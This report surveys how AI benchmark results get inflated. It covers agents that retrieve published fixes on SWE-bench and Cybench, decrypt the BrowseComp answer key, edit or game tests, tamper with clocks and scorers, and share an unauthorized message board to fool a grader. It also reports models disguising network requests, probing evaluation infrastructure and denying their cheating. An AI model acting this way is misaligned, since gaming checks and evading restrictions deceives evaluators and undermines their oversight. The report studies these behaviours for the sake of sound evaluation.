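At the 2025 IMO, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned full marks in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had a perfect score. RedNote said it had submitted the solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading, according to *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі*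 (InternetUA, 2026). The best models can now write full proofs at this level, whatever share of earlier AIME points came from guesses.

Research problems are harder to solve and to grade. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a June 2026 test in which paid experts met for two days to review models' proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and easy to repair. The best model got six or seven of ten problems right, depending on how they counted borderline cases.

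Language models are cheaper graders than experts, but using them can inflate scores again. Petrov and colleagues gave o3-mini the grading scheme and a correct solution for each problem, and it awarded its own proofs 19.5 points where the experts had awarded 0.9. o4-mini's grades were closer to the experts' overall but favored answers from OpenAI's models. A computer can check proofs written in a formal language, including several major proofs of 2026, so they don't depend on such a grader.

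Asking a model to justify an answer can also expose a guess. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models did very well when they only had to say whether a proof was correct, and much worse when they had to explain why in detail. The gap was smaller for the largest and best models, but a 2024 study of a different task found that a similar gap grew with model size. If the newer result holds more widely, tests that grade only the answer understate the progress from weaker models to stronger ones.

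### Rules behind solved puzzles

In ARC puzzles, which test abstract reasoning, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 480 simple puzzles of this type from the ConceptARC benchmark. They asked the models to state the rule as well as draw the grid, and compared the stated rules with those the puzzle designers had intended.

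o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could use Python, compared with 73% for people who saw pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples without capturing the intended idea. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the color in the middle. The colors are represented by arbitrary numbers, and Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and take the second smallest of these, or the only one if there is just one. This gave the right grid but would fail if the researchers numbered the colors differently.

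The difference between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. The researchers couldn't classify the rules for another 19% of the human solutions, and if all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be about 26%. Nobody has tested whether people would use similar shortcuts if they saw numbers instead of pictures. The stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid, although the two matched in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

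When the models saw pictures, a score based on the grid alone was too low rather than too high. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly. It often understood the rule but failed to apply it.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made shortcuts less likely to succeed by testing each rule on ten new grids. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles and tested newer open models on them. Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, solving 63% of individual grids, but no model solved all ten grids on more than 24% of the puzzles.

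A shortcut that works on some grids and fails on others would produce such a drop, but so would occasional mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that finds the right rule for 70% of the puzzles and then gets one grid in ten wrong would solve 63% of the grids, but it would solve all ten grids in only 24% of the puzzles (0.70 × 0.9¹⁰). Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity was similar for puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, even when the rules were otherwise very different. The models had therefore learned some general ideas, but these matched the operations more closely than the concepts the benchmark's designers wanted to test, such as "inside and outside".

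## Agents that look up the published solution

An agent with web access or a command line can also get a right answer by finding a published solution instead of solving the problem. Benchmarks built from repaired bugs or past competition puzzles are especially vulnerable to this, because their solutions were public before the test began.

### Where the answer is during a test

SWE-bench gives the agent a copy of a project from before a known fix. If the copy still includes the project's later history, it contains the fix. The fix is also on the project's public web page and in every newer release. *AuraForge* (2026) reports an audit in which coding agents used all of these sources.

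Looking up a published solution is different from contamination, where the answer is in the training data. Using tasks newer than the model addresses contamination, but an agent can still look up a fix that is online when the test runs. Preventing look-up requires a sealed environment, though cutting off the network doesn't stop a model from using a fix it has memorized.

Removing the later history can greatly reduce how often agents look up the solution. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026) tests agents on diagnosing bugs in software that runs across many machines. In early runs, the folder names included each bug's tracker number, and agents searched the project's history for it. The benchmark's check flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts (28.3%) before the developers removed the later history, and 4 (1.1%) afterwards. Agents can also find solutions online. When *GameLogicBench* (2026) gave five agent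 setups open web access on tasks taken from public game projects, four retrieved the original source code.

### Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool and its own coding model, Composer, measured how much looking up solutions affects results on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. As Jain describes in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an auditing model read the task and the full record of each of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, and judged whether the agent had retrieved the known fix. The auditing model was not told whether the attempt had passed.

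In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9%, it found the fix in the project's history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

Clues in the environment sometimes prompted the search. One task, from a related benchmark, concerned a 2019 bug in the program jq. The test environment included a newer version of jq, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. It inferred that someone had already fixed it and went looking for the fix.

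Cursor then reran the benchmark in a stricter harness that replaced each project's history with a single starting version. It also blocked network access except to a list of package registries, the sites where programs download the software they depend on. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Opus 4.8 therefore lost 14.1 points, about a sixth of its score, even though 63% of its passes had used a retrieved fix. Out of every 100 tasks, it originally passed about 87, and in 55 of those it had looked up the answer. It still passed 73 in the strict harness, so throwing out all 55 would understate what it can solve by leaving only 32. If the stricter rules affected only the tasks with a retrieved fix, the model could solve about 41 of those 55 without help.

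*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a later repair of the same benchmark and a more direct check, reports that a leading model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of them (68%), close to the 74% implied by Cursor's figures. The share of passes that use a shortcut can therefore be several times the share of the score that depends on it.

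The 14 points could still be too high or too low. Blocking the network also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, which would make Cursor's strict score too low. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) points out that some bug reports contain links or images that an agent needs the web to open, although its own tests block the web anyway because the risk of a leak is greater. But the package registries stayed open, and an agent can sometimes get a repaired version of the program from one of them, which would make the strict score too high. A model could also inflate the score by reciting a fix it memorized in training, which neither change prevents.

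It would also be a mistake to subtract 14 points from scores published elsewhere, because the harness affects the score in many ways besides look-up. CodingFleet, a company that offers access to AI coding models, quotes 69.2% for Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, which is below even Cursor's strict score. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, closed the same two routes in its own setup. According to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% there, higher than the 53.4% Anthropic had reported.

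### How much of the gain disappears

Cursor also compared several models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in other programming languages. Recent progress on this benchmark looks quite different depending on which of the two harnesses is used.

| Model (effort setting) | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
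| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rises by 14.8 points in the standard harness and by 6.0 in the strict one, about 60% less. The strict harness cuts the 8.5-point gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 by about half, and it reduces the gain from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 even more, from 6.4 points to 1.6. The published table has no margins of error, and a difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance.

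In the formula A = s + (1 − s)c, s is the share of tasks a model solves by skill, and c is the share of the remaining tasks it solves by looking up the solution. If the strict score is a fair estimate of s, then c was about 1% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 51% for Opus 4.8. This steep rise in c makes the gain look too large.

Increasing effort has a similar but weaker effect. Going from low to maximum effort adds 11.7 points to Opus 4.8's score in the standard harness and 7.7 in the strict one, so about a third of the apparent benefit of more effort came from access to the web and the history.

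The strict harness also changes the ranking. Composer 2.5 is slightly ahead of both GPT models and Opus 4.6 in the standard harness, but behind all three in the strict one. Opus 4.6 moves from last place in the table to third.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results, since its model, Composer 2.5, competes with the others and it argues for benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. However, a self-serving bias is less likely because Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-Bench Pro, at 20.7 points, and Jain therefore advises against treating its standard score as reliable.

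The setup is a more serious limitation. Cursor used copies of the tasks from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history, so a test on current copies should leak less. The gap also varied with the prompt, and agents tried to look up fixes more often when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

Opus 4.6's tiny gap may also be specific to Cursor's setup. If the model had looked up more answers on SWE-bench Multilingual, its standard score would have been inflated too, and less than 60% of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 would have disappeared. The leak also occurs outside Cursor's setup. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a harness built at Amazon, the later history alone inflated scores on SWE-Bench Pro by up to 6.9% for the affected models.

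GPT-5.4 often searched the history in the *DistDebug-Bench* runs, so the GPT models' smaller gaps also don't show that these models rarely look for answers.

### Whether newer models look up more answers

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tracks successive models on SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers work at Scale AI, which created the benchmark. They used language models to search the records of passing attempts for evidence that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate method that affected its grade. In most of the cases, the agent had found the solution in the project's history.

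Among the tasks the team compared, the share with such a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

The newest models may have stopped looking up solutions, or they may have had less opportunity to do so. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not equalize access to the history or the network, so they do not attribute the drop to better alignment.

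If the drop does reflect a change in the models, published scores could now understate progress. Of 49 tasks that Fable 5 passed, it passed 13 without a violation. Fable 5.1 passed only 36 of the same tasks, but 32 of them without a violation. It would score lower on this set despite solving many more of the tasks legitimately, so a model that stops using a shortcut can appear to get worse. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Fable 5 could probably have solved some of the tasks where it had a violation unaided.

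### Two repairs of SWE-Bench Pro

Two teams released corrected versions of SWE-Bench Pro in 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, by Zheng, Shang and colleagues, blocks a list of websites that host code and revises 102 tasks. Dan and colleagues report that after the block, one model failed 186 tasks it had passed before and passed only 15 it had failed before.

If the block had made no difference, chance would have produced about as many changes in each direction. Far fewer went the other way, so luck can account for only a small part of the 186.

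Dan and colleagues' version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, keeps 642 of the 731 tasks. Most of its repairs concern faulty tests and unclear instructions, but in 22 tasks the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. The team rewrote 18 of these tasks and dropped four.

V2 also has stricter network rules than *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* or Cursor's harness. A list of blocked sites works only if it includes every site with a copy of the answer, and CAIS warned that its own block on GitHub might not be enough for more capable models. V2 instead blocks everything except the connection to the model, switches off web tools that run outside the test environment, and removes the fix from the project's history. In one run, a Gemini model disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the permitted address, and the system blocked it.

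With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts (5%) and downloaded the task's own project in 25. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the web far more often, in 57% of attempts, though with a different harness and different tasks. With the network locked, Opus 5 passed 99.4% of the tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems passed 87.2%. Looking up the fixes cannot explain these scores, but memory still could in part, because the fixes were public before the developers trained the models.

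The repaired tasks are a different test, so the rise from Opus 4.8's 73.0% in Cursor's strict harness to Opus 5's 99.4% does not measure progress between the two models. Sealing the environment without changing the tasks is much simpler and allows a cleaner comparison. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes such a setup, with no network access and no history from after the original bug report.

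### Security puzzles with published solutions

Capture-the-flag puzzles have the same weakness as repaired bugs, because players often post their solutions online after a competition. In these puzzles, players attack a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, the flag. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, a company that works on AI and security, tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty puzzles from the Cybench benchmark.

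The agents could search the web. They passed on 41.5% of attempts, but on only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. Of the 22 models, 21 cheated on at least one attempt, mostly by searching the web for a published solution. A language model and a pattern-matching program checked every record, and a person settled the disagreements.

These rates are much higher than in an earlier audit of Cybench, which found cheating in 3.4% of successful attempts. Part of the difference comes from how cheating is defined. Kouremetis and colleagues count a search that names the competition or asks for a solution, even if it finds nothing useful. The basic prompt did not prohibit such searches, so "cheating" here means departing from what the puzzle was meant to test, whether or not the agent broke an instruction.

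The team may overstate the effect of cheating by attributing the whole 15-point gap to it. A model that searches for a solution might have solved the puzzle anyway, and the team's experiment with instructions suggests that this was common. A standard instruction told the models to solve each puzzle legitimately and not to search for the answer. A severe version listed the forbidden actions and warned of automatic failure. The table shows the number of passes with no sign of cheating in parentheses.

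| Model | No instruction | Standard instruction | Severe warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |
| All models | 41.5% (26.1%) | 42.2% (36.0%) | 36.6% (34.4%) |

The average for the standard instruction leaves out one model, Grok 4.20, which mostly stopped without trying.

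Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's original score as inflated fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were clean. But the model solved nine puzzles cleanly when told not to cheat. Opus 4.8 went from eight clean passes to 20. Across all models, the clean rates of 34% to 36% under the two instructions better reflect what the models could do unaided than the original clean rate of 26.1%. By that measure, cheating added roughly 5 to 7 points to the average score, rather than 15.

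The figures for individual models are rough because each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt. The team estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance. Opus 4.8's drop from 20 to 14 under the severe warning is somewhat larger. The warning may have discouraged legitimate work, as the strictest prompt in Ren and colleagues' study of science problems did with Opus 4.7.

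Instructions reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. The number of cheated passes fell from 78 to 30 with the standard instruction and to 11 with the severe one, but eight models still had at least one. An evaluator who needs a reliable score would have to block the published solutions as well.

Neither this study nor one by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that more capable models cheat more. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested on the institute's own security tasks tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability rose. AISI attributes much of the variation to how developers trained each model. The increase Cursor found from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 therefore does not hold for stronger models in general.

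### Web research and the BrowseComp answers

An evaluator can't block web access when the benchmark tests web research. But finding a page about the benchmark doesn't always help an agent. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) compared an agent's accuracy on questions where it had found such a page with its overall accuracy. The agent did better on those questions in four benchmarks and worse in two. Its accuracy rose sharply when it also retrieved explicit answers, reaching 100% on such questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

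Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes how the company tried to stop the agent from looking up answers to Humanity's Last Exam. Anthropic blocked a list of websites and had another model read every transcript for signs that the agent had found the answers. People reviewed the flagged cases, and Anthropic counted confirmed ones as wrong. An improved check later found three more, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

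A more elaborate case became public in March 2026. BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, and its answer key was public only in encrypted form. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 flagged one question as a possible test item, compared it with known benchmarks and identified BrowseComp. It then found a copy of the encrypted answers and decrypted them. This approach worked twice and failed in 16 other attempts.

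Leaked answers had very little effect on the score in a setup where several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together. Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had answered by some unintended route. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 answers wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.87 percentage points instead of 0.24.

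## Agents that exploit the tests or the scoring program

Unlike looking up a published solution, exploiting the tests or the program that runs them can let an agent pass with a wrong answer. Most coding benchmarks count a task as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests. The tests cover only some of the inputs the code should handle, and they often run in the environment where the agent worked.

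### How agents get past the tests

The simplest method is to write code that works only for the cases in the tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write such code deliberately. One task required a program that rewrites database queries, and the model submitted a table of the 16 queries used in the tests. Another required a security option that rejects unsafe arguments, and the model's version rejected only the two unsafe arguments in the tests.

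Some agents change the tests, either by deleting one that fails or by editing the answer it expects. Others leave the test files alone but interfere with the comparison between their output and the expected answer. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark that measures this behavior, found models that returned an object designed to count as equal to anything. Other models tracked how many times the tests had called a function and changed the function's output to match. On tasks that reward speed, an agent can tamper with the clock, as OpenAI's o3 once did.

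Agents can also cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but shared an unauthorized message board. They used it for joint projects to fool the scorer of a cybersecurity benchmark.

Scoring programs are often easy to fool. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automated tool that searches benchmarks for such weaknesses. The tool found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, and its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks whose basic design was sound. But the tool was looking for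 exploits, so its success doesn't show how often ordinary agents use them.

### Detecting exploits

*ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that can't be passed honestly, so there is no need to judge an agent's code. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to reject 7. Agents were told to follow the instructions and to stop and report any conflict, so an agent that passed had almost certainly cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks.

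The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time with either of the two loosest prompts, and 1% of the time with the strictest. The loosest prompt told the model both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the "cheating" under that prompt was a choice between conflicting instructions. On the SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

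Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost zero, but agents then did worse on the original tasks, probably because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Making the test files read-only restored their scores on those tasks and stopped them from editing the tests, though they could still write code for the particular test cases they saw.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods of detecting test exploitation on the same runs. Agents received 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and could edit the test files. The methods were withholding up to ten tests per problem, checking whether the agent had changed the test files, and having language models judge the submitted code. A person reviewed the flagged cases. On nine problems, the tests were faulty or rejected some valid answers.

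On the other 145, the hidden tests did not reliably show whether a solution was legitimate. Three agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI) produced nine solutions that passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one. Four were legitimate attempts, such as correct code that ran too slowly. Two were clear hacks, and three were heuristics, such as a program that calculates the answer for small inputs and returns zero for all large ones. Three more heuristics, all from Claude Code, passed every hidden test because those tests covered the same narrow range as the visible ones.

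The file check caught one Gemini run that had edited the tests. It also flagged five runs in which Gemini had only deleted the test files after passing, which Gabor and colleagues attribute to a habit of cleaning up. The model judges did best, and the hidden tests caught little that the judges had missed. People reviewed only the flagged cases and a sample of the rest, so the number of hacks that all three methods missed isn't known precisely.

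Model judges miss more cheating on larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, where the researchers already knew which passes were illegitimate, the judges detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where a change can involve several files.

An AI judge may be more accurate when it has more to compare. Shetty and Jain (2025) added a GPT-5 judge to GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real software run faster. The judge saw the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a short rubric for telling real improvement from gaming. It judged each case several times, and the majority verdict counted. On average, it flagged about 30% of attempts as hacks. Flagged attempts that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. Some models stored results from earlier calls, and others deleted features to save time. Shetty and Jain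 checked hundreds of the flagged cases by hand, which would reveal false alarms but not hacks that the judge missed.

Researchers can also plant the exploits themselves. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a small file system to 21 text games. Depending on the game, the file system contained a hidden solution, source code with a bug that helps the player, or access to an opponent's instructions. A program recorded each time an agent used one of these. Twelve models did so in an average of 17.2% of their three-game sessions.

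Planting exploits lets designers count hacks exactly, but the program counts opening the solution file as a hack even if the agent then ignores the file. It also can't detect exploits that the designers didn't plant. The rates differ greatly by type of exploit. GPT-5.4 mini used the bug in 40% of sessions and no other exploit, while GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions and the hidden solution in 10%. A single hack rate for a model is therefore a poor guide to what it would do on another benchmark.

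### What the tests allow and what agents submit

Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write code that would pass the tests for 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, without solving the problems. Sonnet tried once with only the information an agent would have and once with the tests as well. An attempt counted as a hack only if it passed those tests but failed an extra test that the correct solution passed. Sonnet hacked 23 tasks. On another 35, it passed with code that the checks couldn't classify, so the share of tasks it could exploit may be as high as 58%.

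These figures depend on which model is looking for exploits. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22% and Sonnet 5.5 in 58%, although both had seen part of the correct repair. Without that partial repair, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32%. Newer models may therefore be able to exploit benchmark tests that earlier models could not.

An exploitable task inflates a score only if a model exploits it. Rajan found that the attack worked on 9 of 112 tasks (8%) in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. A strict review by language models of 1,344 passing submissions from five of the highest-scoring models found 12 (0.9%) that were wrong. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes that the tests failed to catch, not exploits.

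The true share of wrong passes on DeepSWE could be much higher. In 542 of the 1,344 submissions (40%), the program behaved differently from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and the strict review confirmed 12 of those judgments, rejected 20 and left 15 undecided. The TestJack audit, which used other runs and a different rule, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts. The two audits differ mainly in how far they allow a solution to depart from the reference, and neither figure measures deliberate cheating. Rajan did not check real submissions for SWE-Bench Pro V2, so deducting 23 points from published scores would be wrong.

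### Why a hack rate is not score inflation

The number of points that hacking adds to a score depends on three quantities:

points added = h × a × (1 − r).

Here h is the share of attempts that contain a hack, a is the share of those that the scoring program accepts, and r is the share of accepted hacks on tasks that the model would have solved anyway. Suppose 30% of attempts contain a hack, the tests accept 60% of these, and the model would have solved half of those tasks anyway. Hacking then adds 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.50, or 9 points, to the score. The first two numbers match GSO's averages for its correctness tests. GSO also requires at least 95% of the expert's speedup, which excludes many of the hacks that pass those tests, so the effect on its scores should be smaller.

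Many hacks fail. In *EvilGenie*, Claude Code submitted hacks or heuristics on 33 (23%) of the 145 problems with sound tests. Only seven of these passed even the visible tests, so the hacks and heuristics can't have added more than 5 percentage points to its score.

Models sometimes also use exploits on tasks they can solve properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as searching logs or training a small prediction model. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps instead of working through about eight. Without the file, it solved the task properly. Across all models, closing loopholes like this cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%.

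Thaman measured success by recalculating results on hidden data, outside the agent's environment. A weaker scoring program would have inflated the scores more. One DeepSeek model, for example, invented its accuracy figures and submitted an empty file in place of a trained model. The submission passed every automated check visible to the agent, and only the hidden recalculation detected the problem.

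A gap between visible and hidden tests isn't a pure measure of hacking either. *SpecBench* (2026) defines a "reward hacking gap" for long programming tasks as

Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check whether the features work together. An agent could score higher on the visible tests because it wrote code specifically to pass them, or just because combining features is harder.

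In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, with eight attempts at each, and scored the work on hidden cases. On average, models did 18 points better on the cases they could see than on the hidden ones. Cole and colleagues found hardly any cheating. When they gave zero to every attempt in which deliberate cheating had reached the graded work, only 8 of 2,912 scores changed, and no model changed rank. The agents had mostly tuned their solutions to the cases they could see and overestimated how well those solutions would work elsewhere. This tuning did not inflate the ranking, which uses the hidden cases.

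### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a modest number of hacks can transform a result if they fall on the tasks that decide it. METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, roughly of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵏ),

where t is the length of the task and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the chance of success is one half when t equals H. A horizon of two hours means that the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, whatever time the model itself needs.

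When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated such runs.

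| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (2 out of 5) if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating. The horizon comes out above 16 hours only if cheating counts as success.

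Counting runs with cheating as failures assumes that the model would have failed every time without cheating. That is often too harsh, since a model that had copied published fixes on SWE-Bench Pro could solve most of the same tasks without them. Counting the runs as successes assumes that the model would always have succeeded, which is even less likely on tasks hard enough to encourage cheating.

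Dropping the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have solved those tasks as often as the ones it attempted honestly. Roth and colleagues found that most models hack more as tasks get harder, so the remaining runs are probably on easier tasks than average. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the runs left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating the horizon, so the confidence interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

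Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to predict useful work, because a program that only fools its tests is useless to a customer. But it probably underestimates what the model can do. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. To measure the horizon properly, METR would have to close the exploits and rerun the tasks.

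### The AI Security Institute's study

A July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model tested on its security tasks sometimes tried to cheat. The study counts all attempts, including those that failed. AISI says that staff review the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand, and that to the best of its knowledge no model cheated in them without being caught. Cheating that reviewers catch doesn't inflate those results. But this assurance depends on how well the review works, and AISI acknowledges that its automated monitor may miss some cases.

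Asking models whether they cheated is a poor way to check their scores. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked about their conduct, and they described it as wrong less than half of the time. Some admitted what they had done but said that the rules allowed it. AISI thinks these may be genuine misunderstandings, but that would not make the answers any more useful.

According to The Decoder, GPT-5 models mostly cheated by attacking systems outside the task or searching the internet, while Claude models more often got around the restrictions of their test environment. The most persistent attempt came on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt earned no points, but like the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, this task shows what a model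 may do when it cannot solve it honestly.

Blocking one way to cheat can also lead agents to try another. When Kouremetis and colleagues sternly warned models not to cheat on security puzzles, the models cheated less, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test infrastructure.

### Whether stronger models hack more

*ImpossibleBench* found higher cheating rates in more capable models overall, but within the Claude family, the newer and more capable models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rogero argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. AISI saw no clear relation between cheating and capability, and *EvilGenie* found no significant trend over time.

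Thaman's results show that hacking and ability are only loosely connected. The table lists six of the 13 models. The hard versions of the tasks require more work but allow the same exploits.

| Model | Tasks solved | Runs with an exploit | The same, on hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
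| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but on the standard versions Claude Opus 4.5 never used an exploit, while o3 did in about one run in eight. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 started from the same pretrained model, but R1-Zero was then trained only with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly on example answers. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of runs and V3 in 0.6%. This difference fits the evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen hacking, though the two models' training also differed in other ways.

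All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard versions, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies. When the set of tasks is fixed, a stronger model can solve more of the tasks without exploits, so its exploit rate may fall. The rate may rise again when developers move to harder benchmarks. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility about the decline in exploits they saw in Anthropic's reasoning models.

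The gap between visible and hidden tests can't settle the question either. A model that passes nearly every hidden test can only have a small gap, even if it exploits the visible tests. In *OWE-Bench*, the gap was 10 to 22 points for ten of eleven models and 35 points for Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked only eighth.

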